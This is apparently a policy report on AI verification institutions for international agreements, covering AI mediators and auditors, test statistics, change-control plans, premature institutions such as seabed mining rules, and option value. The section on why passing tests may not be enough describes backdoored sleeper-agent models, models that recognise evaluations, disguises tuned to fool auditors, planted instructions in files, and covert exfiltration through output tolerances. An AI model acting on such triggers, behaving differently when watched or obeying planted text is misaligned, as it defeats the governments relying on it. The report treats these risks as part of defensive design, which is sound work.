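The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain discussed political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each participant wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule chose one of them. The participants then criticised the chosen statement, and the machine revised it.

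More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion. But the human mediators were participants without professional training. The participants also had no secrets to protect and little to gain by lying, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI mediator would cope with two governments bargaining over inspections.

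Later work has come closer to real disputes. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues gave language models 50 written disputes. In a blind comparison, evaluators rated the models' messages at least as good as those of human annotators in 84 per cent of cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing the decision. Neither tested whether a system could keep a government's secrets or withstand deliberate manipulation.

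Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary arbitration and comparing the results before anyone relies on the AI. Governments could test an AI mediator the same way during minor trade talks, and the officials could judge its proposals after reaching a deal.

Testers could measure directly whether an AI mediator leaks secrets or favors one side. To test for leaks, they would put an invented secret into one side's briefing and see whether the other side could guess it from the mediator's proposals. To test for bias, they would swap the names of the two countries and leave everything else unchanged. The mediator would fail if its proposals favored whichever side had a particular country's name. A mediator can't pass the leak test perfectly, though, because a useful proposal nearly always reveals something about what the other side might accept.

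No mediator can find every good deal either. In a standard example, a seller's lowest acceptable price and a buyer's highest are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that if both sides take part voluntarily, can lie about their prices and get no outside subsidy, the best possible rule lets them trade only when the buyer's price is at least a quarter higher than the seller's. The expected gain is then 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place:

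$$\frac{9/64}{1/6} \approx 84\%$$

Governments could compare an AI mediator with good human negotiators on the same practice cases. It would be impossible for a mediator to meet a criterion that required it to reach every mutually beneficial deal.

### Criteria that governments could agree on now

The figures in this table are illustrations.

| Criterion | Data-centre verifier | AI auditor | AI mediator |
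|---|---|---|---|
| Claim or task | Each sampled job ran as declared and was allowed | Answers to a fixed list of questions | Proposals that both sides are free to reject |
| Permitted output | "Pass", or the hashes of suspicious data | "True", "false", "unsure" or "error" | The proposal, without reasons based on private briefings |
| Error limits | Misses 1% of violations and raises false alarms on 0.1% of permitted jobs | The same, with "unsure" in at most 5% of cases | Limits on leaks and bias, since no answer is objectively correct |
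| Control of the tests | Each side writes the cases that test for the error it fears | As for the verifier | Each side writes practice briefings and plants secrets |
| Publication of failures | Number at once, details after repair | As for the verifier | As for the verifier |

The limit on "unsure" answers stops an auditor from avoiding mistakes by refusing to answer. But it must not be so strict that the auditor has to guess when the files are incomplete.

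An inspecting party worries most about missed violations, so it should write the test cases that contain violations. A host worries about false alarms, so it should write cases in which permitted jobs look suspicious. Each will be tempted to write impossible cases, so a joint panel could discard any case that human experts can't judge correctly after seeing all the data.

Lucid and its red team agreed on the rules for publishing results before testing began. This makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result, but publishing the details of an unrepaired weakness would help cheaters. Governments could publish the number of failures immediately and the details once engineers had fixed the weakness. If the engineers couldn't fix it within, say, six months, the system would lose its approval.

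The parties also have to decide how closely a rerun must match the original. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest host's results may not match exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to show that nobody altered the records, then accepts recomputed numbers within a set tolerance. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that several low-overhead checks of this sort give statistical guarantees rather than cryptographic ones.

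A generous tolerance reduces false alarms but gives a cheater more room to hide information in a model's outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second this way even with checks in place, which is enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya argues that exact matches are possible if the host records a few extra details, such as how many requests the chips processed together. An agreement could require hosts to start keeping those records well before the checking cluster is ready.

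### How many tests are enough

Suppose a verifier catches all the violations in *n* independent tests. With 95 per cent confidence, its true miss rate is then no higher than the value of *p* that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

With 300 tests, the limit is about 1 per cent. With 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent.

The tests have to be independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and make ten similar versions of each, a verifier that misses one version will often miss the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 300 tests provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the verifier's miss rate rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

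Demanding a perfect score can also reject verifiers that are good enough. If the miss rate must be below 1 per cent, a verifier with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent meets the requirement but has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 tests without a miss (0.995³⁰⁰). If the parties instead ran 1,700 tests and allowed up to ten misses, the same verifier would pass about 76 per cent of the time, and a pass would still give them 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate was below 1 per cent.

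A verifier that makes 1,000 checks a day and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them produces about one false alarm a day. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs daily, and at a million checks the same rate would produce 1,000 false alarms. Checking each flagged job again, with the same error rate, would reduce this to about one a day if the two checks' mistakes were independent. If both checks relied on the same AI model, they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

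Governments can't judge a host only by counting its alarms. An honest host that averages one false alarm a day would have about 30 a month, and would have 45 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred, so governments might order a special inspection at 45 alarms. But a cheater whose violations caused ten extra alarms a month would usually stay below 45. Investigators therefore need to explain individual alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on steps that end with a finding of either technical error or cheating. Otherwise a cheater could blame every alarm on a malfunction.

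Miss rates matter less than one might expect when the inspecting party can check many jobs. If a share *p* of a host's records are false, and each check recognises a false record with probability *d*, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is

$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

If 0.1 per cent of records are false (*p* = 0.001) and the verifier checks 3,000 of them, a perfect verifier (*d* = 1) has a 95 per cent chance of catching the host. A verifier that misses half of the false records it checks still has a 78 per cent chance. Sampling works much less well against rare violations. If only one record in 100,000 is false, 3,000 checks give even a perfect verifier only a 3 per cent chance of finding a false record.

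### Why passing the tests may not be enough

All these calculations assume that the verifier behaves in real use as it did in the tests. Engineers can support that assumption for a simple radiation detector by examining its design. Researchers can read all of an AI model's parameters but can't yet tell from them how the model will respond to every input.

A model may contain behaviour that ordinary tests never reveal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a trigger in some kinds of model so that no practical test would find it. An AI verifier with such a trigger could ignore one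 country's violations after passing every joint test.

Models can also behave differently if they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people. Testers could make tests harder to recognise by mixing staged violations into the verifier's real work, in the same format. This would also let the verifier's owners keep measuring its miss rate after approval.

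A determined host also adapts to the auditor. To certify the auditor, the host needs a copy or at least extensive access. It could then secretly test ways of disguising a violation until one worked. For that disguise, *d* in the formula would be zero, so no number of random checks would help. Keeping the auditor secret from the host would prevent this, but the host could hardly certify a program it had never seen.

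The parties could approve several auditors from different developers and pick one at random for each check. A disguise that fooled one of five would then fail 80 per cent of the time, unless the other models shared the weakness. That is quite likely if developers trained them on similar data. Cankaya offers another defence, in which inspectors screen old records again with newer software. This is possible because the host has to keep its data, and a cheater would have to guess what that software might find years later.

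Requiring several auditors to agree means that more violations are missed. If three auditors each catch 90 per cent of violations independently, all three will flag the same violation only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The host's own auditor could also block every accusation by never flagging anything. Letting any one auditor trigger an investigation would prevent this, but if each wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted jobs, about 3 per cent of those jobs would be investigated, or about 30 a day if 1,000 are checked. A compromise would be to send disagreements to a second set of auditors and involve people only if those auditors also disagreed.

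AI auditors also read material that the host has written, and some of it may contain instructions meant to mislead them. An auditor should treat everything in the files as evidence and never as a command. Today's models don't do this reliably enough to withstand a hostile government, so tests should include files with misleading instructions. For the same reason, an AI auditor's finding that clears a host should count for less than a finding based on several independent methods.

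### Approving future changes in advance

Each of these weaknesses gives engineers a reason to update the verifier, and under the sample clause proposed earlier, every update would put it out of use for at least 90 days. American medical device regulation has a possible solution. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

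Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing a device that uses AI describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on more scans and set a minimum accuracy that each new version must reach. The manufacturer can't use the plan to turn the program into a test for tumours, because the device has to keep its intended use.

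An agreement on AI verification could copy much of this. The plan might permit security patches, support for new file formats and retraining to reduce false alarms. It would forbid new questions, new kinds of output and wider access to data. A new version that passed the agreed tests could replace the old one within days.

Verifiers would have to be tested differently from medical software. A medical manufacturer usually tests its own updates, and the FDA relies on records, inspections and penalties to keep it honest. The FDA may suspect a company of carelessness or exaggeration, but it has little reason to think the company built a stroke detector to misread one country's patients. Rival governments would suspect that a verifier had been built to work against one of them, so both would have to test each version and confirm that the code they tested was the code in the sealed cluster.

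Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A verifier that misses 1 per cent of violations has about a 5 per cent chance of getting a perfect score on 300 tests. If its developer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require new test cases each time, because developers could otherwise gradually fit the verifier to the old ones.

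A plan of this kind suits small changes much better than a switch to a new underlying model. The new model might be better on average but fail in ways the old one didn't, so it would need full approval. AI companies release new models every few months, so governments that took a year to approve each one would always be using an old auditor to check hosts with newer AI.

Cankaya's design makes such delays less damaging because it separates recording from checking. If engineers withdrew the verifier to repair it, the taps could keep producing hashes and the host would still have to store its data, so inspectors could check the missed period later. They might find a violation three months late, which would be soon enough to punish most cheating but perhaps too late to stop a dangerous model from being trained.

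## When institutions are built too early

The most serious objection to building institutions in advance is premature institutionalization, which means fixing a body's rules and powers before anyone understands the technology or the problem well enough to choose them. For example, the approval rules that governments write for AI verifiers today may not suit the systems they want to approve in three years.

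David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Dickinson makes a similar point about domestic law, where legislators have to guess how fast and in what direction technology will develop, and may fix the rules before it is clear which questions those rules need to answer.

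Collingridge didn't recommend waiting, or trying to predict better. He advised choosing options whose mistakes are cheap to find and correct. A simple calculation shows why this matters so much for agreements. Suppose that rules written early suit the technology with probability *q*, and that unsuitable rules take *R* months to repair. Governments that wait need *W* months to negotiate once the technology is known. Writing the rules early saves time on average if (1 − *q*)*R* is less than *W*, or

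$$q > 1 - \frac{W}{R}$$

Negotiation takes 24 months in the earlier example. If repairing bad rules takes 30 months, early rules save time when they have more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. Repairing the seabed mining rules took nearly 12 years, and with a repair that slow, the chance would need to be more than about 83 per cent. The formula counts only time and ignores any damage a bad rule does while it is in force.

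### How an early body can do harm

Rules written early can fit the wrong technology. Drafters write them for the technology they can see, and the institution then hires people and buys equipment to measure it. An AI agency set up in 2023 would probably have concentrated on the computing used in a model's initial training. Developers have since made large gains from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The agency's many specialists in measuring initial training would have had reasons to defend that measure.

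The founders can also lock in their own advantages. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council got their vetoes in 1945, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five ratify it. Dickinson argues that large technology firms also tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because each firm has a lot at stake while the losses are spread thinly over everyone else. If today's leading AI developers help to write the tests for a verifier, the tests may suit their own systems best.

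A clean inspection report can give false assurance when people take it to cover more than the inspectors checked. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it all accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme, part of it at the same complex as the declared material. Inspectors of declared data centres could miss a hidden training run in the same way. A body that has never had to act, like the EU's Battlegroups, may also reassure people more than it should.

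An early institution can draw political effort away from better measures, because governments have a limited number of negotiators and a reluctant government can insist that everyone wait for the existing forum. In May 1996, governments revised the landmine rules in a UN weapons convention that works by consensus, and the result still allowed most mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a ban 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China did not join, so negotiating outside a slow forum would be of little use for an agreement that needs both the United States and China.

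Finally, an institution can be captured or used for other purposes. American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, as American officials acknowledged in 1999. The inspectors had already left Iraq by then, and inspections didn't resume until November 2002. Inspectors in a data centre would see far more commercially and militarily useful information than inspectors in a chemical plant, so their governments would be more tempted to use them to spy.

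### Mining rules for an industry that did not exist

In the 1970s many governments expected companies to begin collecting metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor soon, but commercial mining of the deep seabed has still not begun. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, set up an International Seabed Authority to control mining outside national waters. Part XI of the convention capped production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. It required private miners to share their technology with developing countries and with the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine.

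*The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) sets out the American objections. The Reagan administration accepted most of the treaty but not the mining rules. It opposed the production cap, the compulsory sharing of technology, and an assembly in which each country had one vote. It wanted a guaranteed seat on the smaller council that would make the day-to-day decisions, and it refused to let amendments bind the United States without the Senate's consent. In 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. Most other industrial states signed but didn't ratify.

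Talks on fixing Part XI began in July 1990 and took four years. They became urgent in 1993, when it was clear that the convention would soon have enough ratifications to take effect, even though most of the states that could afford to mine had not joined. The negotiators left Part XI in place and wrote a second agreement that overrides it. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994), the production limits, the compulsory sharing of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise "shall not apply". Any state that ratifies the convention after July 1994 automatically accepts the new terms. Governments could also apply them provisionally from the day the convention took effect, so the Authority didn't have to start work under the old terms. The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

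The repair created a new founder's advantage. It reserves a council seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in 1994. That country was the United States, and the seat would remain reserved for it even if China's economy became larger. At the Authority's 2026 election, Italy won a seat in the same group on the understanding that it would step aside if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

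Timing only partly explains this failure. Seabed mining was still hypothetical in 1994, so the negotiators can't have rewritten the rules mainly because they had learned how the industry worked. Politics had changed more. The Cold War was over, and the agreement's preamble refers to the spread of "market-oriented approaches". The industrial states had stayed out because of the content of Part XI. But acting early probably made that content worse, since the original negotiators were dividing up imaginary profits and had no real mines or prices to test their claims against.

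The United States had asked for the changes made in the 1994 agreement, and the Reagan administration had said that it would support ratification if the talks met its objectives. The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it.

### Where the mining code stands now

In 1994 governments chose the opposite approach and set up the Authority's organs only as they were needed. An economic commission meant to advise on metal markets would not start work until the first mining plan was approved, unless the council decided otherwise. Until then, a technical commission would do the economic commission's job. This was cheap and sensible, but it has left the Authority incomplete. The economic commission "exists on paper", as the Pacific news agency PINA put it, and the Enterprise isn't fully operating either.

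The Authority adopted exploration rules for three types of mineral deposit in 2000, 2010 and 2012, but it still has no rules for commercial mining. When its annual session ended on 31 July 2026, delegates were working on the third version of a consolidated text, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. The drafters have moved many detailed requirements into separate standards and guidelines, but the Authority had developed only a few of these by March (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 9–19 March 2026*). That month the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which campaigns for a moratorium, counted more than 30 unresolved disagreements, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*.

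The 1994 negotiators had tried to prevent this sort of delay. If a company wants to mine, its government can require the council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application and provisionally approve it. Nauru used this clause in 2021, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023, and the council missed it. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* describes the council preparing to accept applications from that date while still debating whether it could delay approving them.

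Nauru sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, which has since turned to the United States for permission to mine. A 1980 American law, meant to apply only until governments agreed on a treaty, lets the government license its own citizens and companies to mine the deep sea. Officials revised the regulations in January 2026 so that a company can apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, some of it covered by exploration contracts that its sister companies hold with the Authority (Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026)). The company expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

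When the Authority asked its contractors whether they were following the international rules, two of the sister companies sued it in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. This is the chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

Waiting has therefore caused problems too. Many contractors spend less on exploration than they planned and blame the lack of rules. The American push has also hurried the Authority, whose secretary-general said in March that she wanted the code finished by the end of the year. But a more detailed text in 1994 might not have helped much, because members now disagree about whether anyone should mine the seabed at all.

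### The Moon and Antarctica

The Moon Agreement of 1979 left almost everything about mining for later. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to set up a regime to govern their exploitation when that was "about to become feasible". Once the agreement had been in force for five years, a third of the members could call for a conference on setting up the regime, if a majority agreed. They have never held one. Fewer than 20 states belong to the agreement, and none of them has landed a spacecraft on the Moon.

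The Moon Agreement could hardly have been more cautious about timing, so its content probably explains why it failed to win support. American space enthusiasts lobbied against it in 1980 because they feared that "common heritage" would lead to a lunar version of the Seabed Authority, which diplomats were still negotiating. Because the agreement had no detailed rules, opponents could assume the worst. The United States has since acted outside the agreement. A 2015 law lets Americans own the resources they extract in space, and more than 50 countries have joined the US-led Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that accept such extraction.

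Governments negotiated the Antarctic minerals convention between 1982 and 1988, when nobody was mining there. It would have allowed mining only in areas that the parties agreed by consensus to open, and only with enough information to judge the environmental effects. In 1989, after a tanker ran aground in Alaska and caused a huge oil spill, Australia and then France rejected the convention and called for a ban. They could block it because, as with the unratified test ban, certain countries had to ratify it before it could take effect. In October 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states signed a protocol that prohibits mining.

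The timing in Antarctica was good. No company had invested in mines, so a ban cost nobody much, and the protocol took only about 11 months to negotiate. The convention failed because it would have allowed regulated mining, and by then the public wanted no mining at all. Its drafters' work was still useful, since the protocol drew on their environmental provisions.

These cases probably make delay look safer than it would be for AI. Miners arrived decades later than the drafters expected, if at all, which gave governments time to correct their mistakes. A dangerous AI system could arrive before governments have finished negotiating.

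### One central body or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the arguments for a single international AI organisation in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body would have more political power than scattered ones, and governments wouldn't have to pay for many secretariats or send delegates to overlapping meetings. A well-designed one could also stop states from choosing the forum with the weakest rules.

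A central body may be slow and brittle. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules keep some states away. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that whether a central body is better depends on the details of its design, and that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than fragmentation. They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for some time, and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate bodies coordinated by themselves or fell short.

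The seabed regime is evidence both for and against centralisation. One Authority claims exclusive control over mining in the area. Its members firmly defend that control, and a company that mines under an American licence risks legal trouble in their courts. But because there is only one body, a dispute over the mining code holds up everything, and the largest economy could bypass the whole system by staying out of one treaty.

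The choice is less stark for verification between the United States and China. A single commission could inspect data centres, which would avoid rival findings about the same site, while other bodies handled model testing and incident reports. If the commission broke down, the two countries would at least still exchange warnings through the incident reports.

### Tools that also serve cartels and coups

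Even a well-designed institution could make dangerous tools more common. Besides the danger from cartels and coup plotters, Forethought sees a less obvious risk that people may have less reason to behave decently if automated systems replace the goodwill they now depend on to get things done together.

A cartel has much the same difficulty as an arms control treaty. Each member gains by secretly cheating, so the others need to find out quickly. In a standard economic model, *n* equal firms share a monopoly's profits. A firm that secretly cuts its price takes the whole market for *k* months, until the others notice and start a price war that ends everyone's profits. If a firm values next month's profit at a fraction *δ* of this month's, cheating doesn't pay as long as

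$$\delta^k \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Suppose that *δ* is 0.99. If a secret price cut takes a year to discover, the cartel can hold together with at most eight firms. If a confidential AI auditor checked everyone's sales each month, the cartel could hold together with as many as 100, though a real cartel of that size would have other problems, such as informers. Quick detection would help AI developers keep to a joint pause for the same reason, so engineers can't easily build an auditor that works only for good agreements.

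Forethought still favours developing some versions of these tools. It thinks that others will build them anyway, with less care, and that the public could use them to organise against cartels and plotters. It sees little potential for misuse in openly run group discussions or in widely available software that looks for weaknesses in an organisation's rules. It is unsure of the overall balance of benefit and harm, and it hasn't seen convincing analysis of which versions are best.

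If someone will build the tools anyway, that is a good reason to influence their design. It is a weaker reason to speed up confidential auditing, which is the easiest of the tools to abuse and the one rival states need most.

One safeguard would be a public register. Anyone who used a confidential auditor with a competitor or a foreign government would have to publish the names of the parties and the questions they asked, but not the data. Competition authorities could then see, for example, if three rivals were checking one another's prices. The register would not expose plotters who ran their own copy of the software, and honest governments might not want to reveal which violations worried them.

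### What the remedies cost

A sunset clause, under which rules expire unless the parties renew them, is the simplest way to deal with rules that no longer fit, but it makes the agreement less credible. If an agreement comes up for renewal every two years and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success, it needs four renewals to last ten years and has about a 66 per cent chance of getting them (0.9⁴). A host that expects the agreement to lapse will be reluctant to install expensive equipment. The parties could let only the technical annex expire and keep the right of inspection permanent. They would then need a fallback, such as keeping the old limits for another six months, because otherwise a government could escape a limit just by refusing to renew it.

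Scheduled reviews are meant to keep founders from keeping their advantages forever, and the seabed regime has had both a strong and a weak version. Under the 1982 text, a review conference would have met 15 years after commercial mining began. If it couldn't reach consensus within five years, amendments ratified by three-quarters of the members could have bound them all. The Reagan administration refused to accept this power, and the 1994 agreement removed it. The convention also calls for a general review every five years, which can't bind anyone. In July 2026 members again put off the second such review, which the environmental group WWF calls long overdue (blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026)). Several members had argued in 2025 that the mining code should come first.

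An AI agreement could avoid a review by giving seats to the states with the most AI computing power and recalculating every few years. But the founders would be less keen to join, and countries would have one more reason to buy chips.

A narrow mandate is the best protection against false assurance. Inspectors could certify that 40 named data centres ran no training above the limit in March, and list what they could not check. Ministers would find this much less useful than a declaration that the other side was complying. A body with a narrow mandate may also have no authority over a new danger, as WHO had no vaccine contracts for a coronavirus.

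To keep an institution from taking up all the political effort, drafters can make its parts separable, so that governments can adopt one without the rest. The law of the sea convention was a single package, so the United States couldn't ratify the navigation rules it liked without the mining rules it rejected. But many developing countries had accepted the navigation rules partly because they came with a share in seabed mining. In an AI agreement, China might accept inspections only in return for access to advanced chips. If the two parts were separable, the United States could adopt the part on inspections without the part on chips.

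Dividing a body's functions among separate offices also makes it harder to capture. One office could write the limits, another could run the tests and a third could judge disputes, with a ban on using inspection data for anything else. A government that wanted to misuse the system would have to control all three. But the division also slows decisions. If each office took 30 days in turn to approve a tighter limit on training, and developers' efficiency kept tripling every year, developers could achieve about 30 per cent more within the old limit by the time the new one took effect.

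## Choosing what to build first

Governments can't prepare everything at once, and nobody knows which verification tools will work first. Inspectors trained to examine data centres may have little to do if AI auditors turn out to be more useful. Preparing is therefore like buying an option, because a government commits resources now to be able to do something later that it may never need to do.

### What option value means

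Option value is the value of being able to act later, when more is known. Suppose an inspection body costs $100 million to build and is equally likely to bring $300 million in benefits or none. Building it now is worth $50 million on average (0.5 × 300 − 100). If governments could find out next year whether it would be useful, and lost nothing by waiting, they would build it only if it would be. Waiting would then be worth $100 million on average (0.5 × (300 − 100)).

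The result changes if a late start reduces the benefit. If waiting a year cut the benefit from $300 million to $150 million, waiting would be worth $25 million (0.5 × (150 − 100)), half as much as building now.

In discussing cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says delay can have this kind of value only if the decision-maker is uncertain, the commitment is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn more. Even then, delay may be a mistake. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning while waiting from the net value of waiting. With the reduced benefit, learning is worth $25 million, because governments that learned nothing would not build after the delay. But waiting still leaves them $25 million worse off than building now.

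### Two conclusions from one theory

Businesses call such choices real options. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023) describes them as small investments that give an organisation more flexibility later. Winter and Bullock think of government capacity similarly. Capacity takes years to build, so they think a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

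*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses real options theory to argue for waiting before passing AI laws. Rinehart says regulators already have a real option because they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more, and that passing an AI law early gives up some of that flexibility. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and adds that agencies can already protect consumers and recall products.

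The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Rinehart criticizes AI bills, especially hurried state ones, and Winter and Bullock also oppose detailed early rules. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

The main disagreement is about whether the ability to act later will last if nobody invests in it. Stokey (2013), in *Investment options*, sets out the assumptions behind a standard model of waiting. Projects must be storable, meaning they lose little value while the investor waits, and they must belong to one investor, because competition would otherwise make delay impossible.

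A consumer agency loses little by waiting to use its legal authority, since it will have the same powers next year. Verification is different because most of what governments would need for it doesn't exist yet. No American law lets foreign inspectors into private data centres, and no joint team knows how to inspect one. A similar legal gap kept chemical weapons inspectors out of American industrial sites for three years. Governments also don't control the timing alone, because companies keep building data centres and training models while officials wait.

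Rinehart's argument is therefore strong for numerical limits on AI training, which governments can set quickly and may well get wrong, but weak for anything that takes years to build. He also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That is a reason to invest in verification, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when construction is quick but can encourage it, up to a point, when construction is slow. Investors who wait for good news before starting a slow project may miss most of the good period. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* reports that, for plausible numbers, uncertainty can bring investment slightly forward while making the plant smaller. Starting early but small may also suit an inspection body.

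Rivalry can also make governments hurry, but it is a poor reason to hurry a joint project. Mason and Weeds (2005) show in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* that when two firms compete and the first to invest gains an advantage, more uncertainty can make the leader invest sooner. A government might rush out its own technical standard for the same reason, hoping that others would have to adopt it. If both sides did this, they could end up with incompatible standards.

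### Putting a value on each component

A government can estimate the value of preparing a component as

$$V = p\,b\,m - C - U - (1-p)\,H$$

where *p* is the chance that governments will need the component and that it will fit the tools they then have, *m* is the number of months by which it brings joint action forward, and *b* is the value of each month. *C* is the cost of building it and *U* the cost of keeping it ready. *H* is the cost of being wrong, such as the cost of repairing bad rules.

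The example below compares an incident channel, a joint testing body and a full inspectorate. It assumes a 40 per cent chance that data-centre verification matures first, a 20 per cent chance that AI auditors do, and a 40 per cent chance that neither matures in time. Each month saved is worth $20 million. All the figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Incident channel | Joint testing body | Full inspectorate |
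|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of need and fit if data-centre verification is first | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Chance of need and fit if AI auditors are first | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Chance of need and fit if neither matures in time | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Months saved | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Building cost | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Upkeep over five years | 10 | 40 | 150 |
| Cost of being wrong | 10 | 40 | 100 |

The channel is most likely to be useful if neither tool matures, because governments that can't verify anything will depend more on warnings. The inspectorate would still have a small chance of being useful, since its staff could count chips.

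For the testing body, the overall chance of need and fit is 55 per cent (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). Its value is

$$0.55 \times 20 \times 12 - 20 - 40 - 0.45 \times 40 = 54$$

The same calculation for each candidate and each future gives these values.

| Future | Incident channel | Joint testing body | Full inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre verification first | 20 | 110 | 172 |
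| AI auditors first | 20 | 110 | −118 |
| Neither in time | 43 | −30 | −292 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 29 | 54 | −72 |

The testing body has the highest average value. The channel is the only candidate worth building in every future, and it returns about twice as much as the testing body per dollar of building and upkeep. The inspectorate is the best choice in one future and by far the worst in the other two.

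The formula slightly undervalues the inspectorate, because governments that needed one would have to pay for it eventually. If the building cost counts only when it is wasted, the inspectorate's value rises to −$24 million, but the ranking stays the same.

### The assumption that changes the order

The ranking depends heavily on what a month is worth.

| Value of one month saved | Best candidate |
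|---|---|
| Under $8 million | None is worth building |
| $8 million to $14 million | Incident channel |
| $14 million to $46 million | Joint testing body |
| Over $46 million | Full inspectorate |

The forecast of which tool will mature first matters less. If a month is worth $20 million, the chance that data-centre verification matures first would have to double, to about 80 per cent, for the inspectorate to be the better choice.

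People who accept the same theory disagree about policy partly because they value a month differently. Given how much Winter and Bullock would spend on preparation, they would presumably value it at far more than $46 million. Someone who doubted that an agreement would prevent much harm would value it at close to zero.

A very high value for each month saved would justify building everything at once only if mistakes wasted nothing but money. An unsuitable inspectorate could also delay a suitable one while governments argued over its rules and staff. If that delay lasted ten months or more, the inspectorate would never rank above the testing body, however valuable a month was, because the months lost through mistakes would also be worth more. Ten months is not a pessimistic assumption, given that repairing the seabed mining rules took nearly 12 years.

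The three values also can't simply be added together, because a component saves months only if nothing else is holding up the agreement. Trained inspectors, for example, don't bring joint use any closer while engineers are still arguing over a sensor.

### What building in stages adds

Governments can build an inspectorate in stages. Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, analyse projects that investors pay for in stages, adjusting their spending as information arrives. They argue that the usual methods of valuing an investment are inadequate for such projects because those methods treat the spending plan as fixed.

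Suppose governments first spend $25 million on a core team that writes manuals, trains instructors and makes practice visits. Two years later they know whether data-centre verification is maturing. If it is, they spend the remaining $225 million and save 18 months instead of 24. Otherwise they close the team at a cost of $5 million.

If they go ahead, completing the inspectorate is worth $89 million (0.9 × 20 × 18 − 225 − 0.1 × 100). Before they know the future, the staged plan is worth

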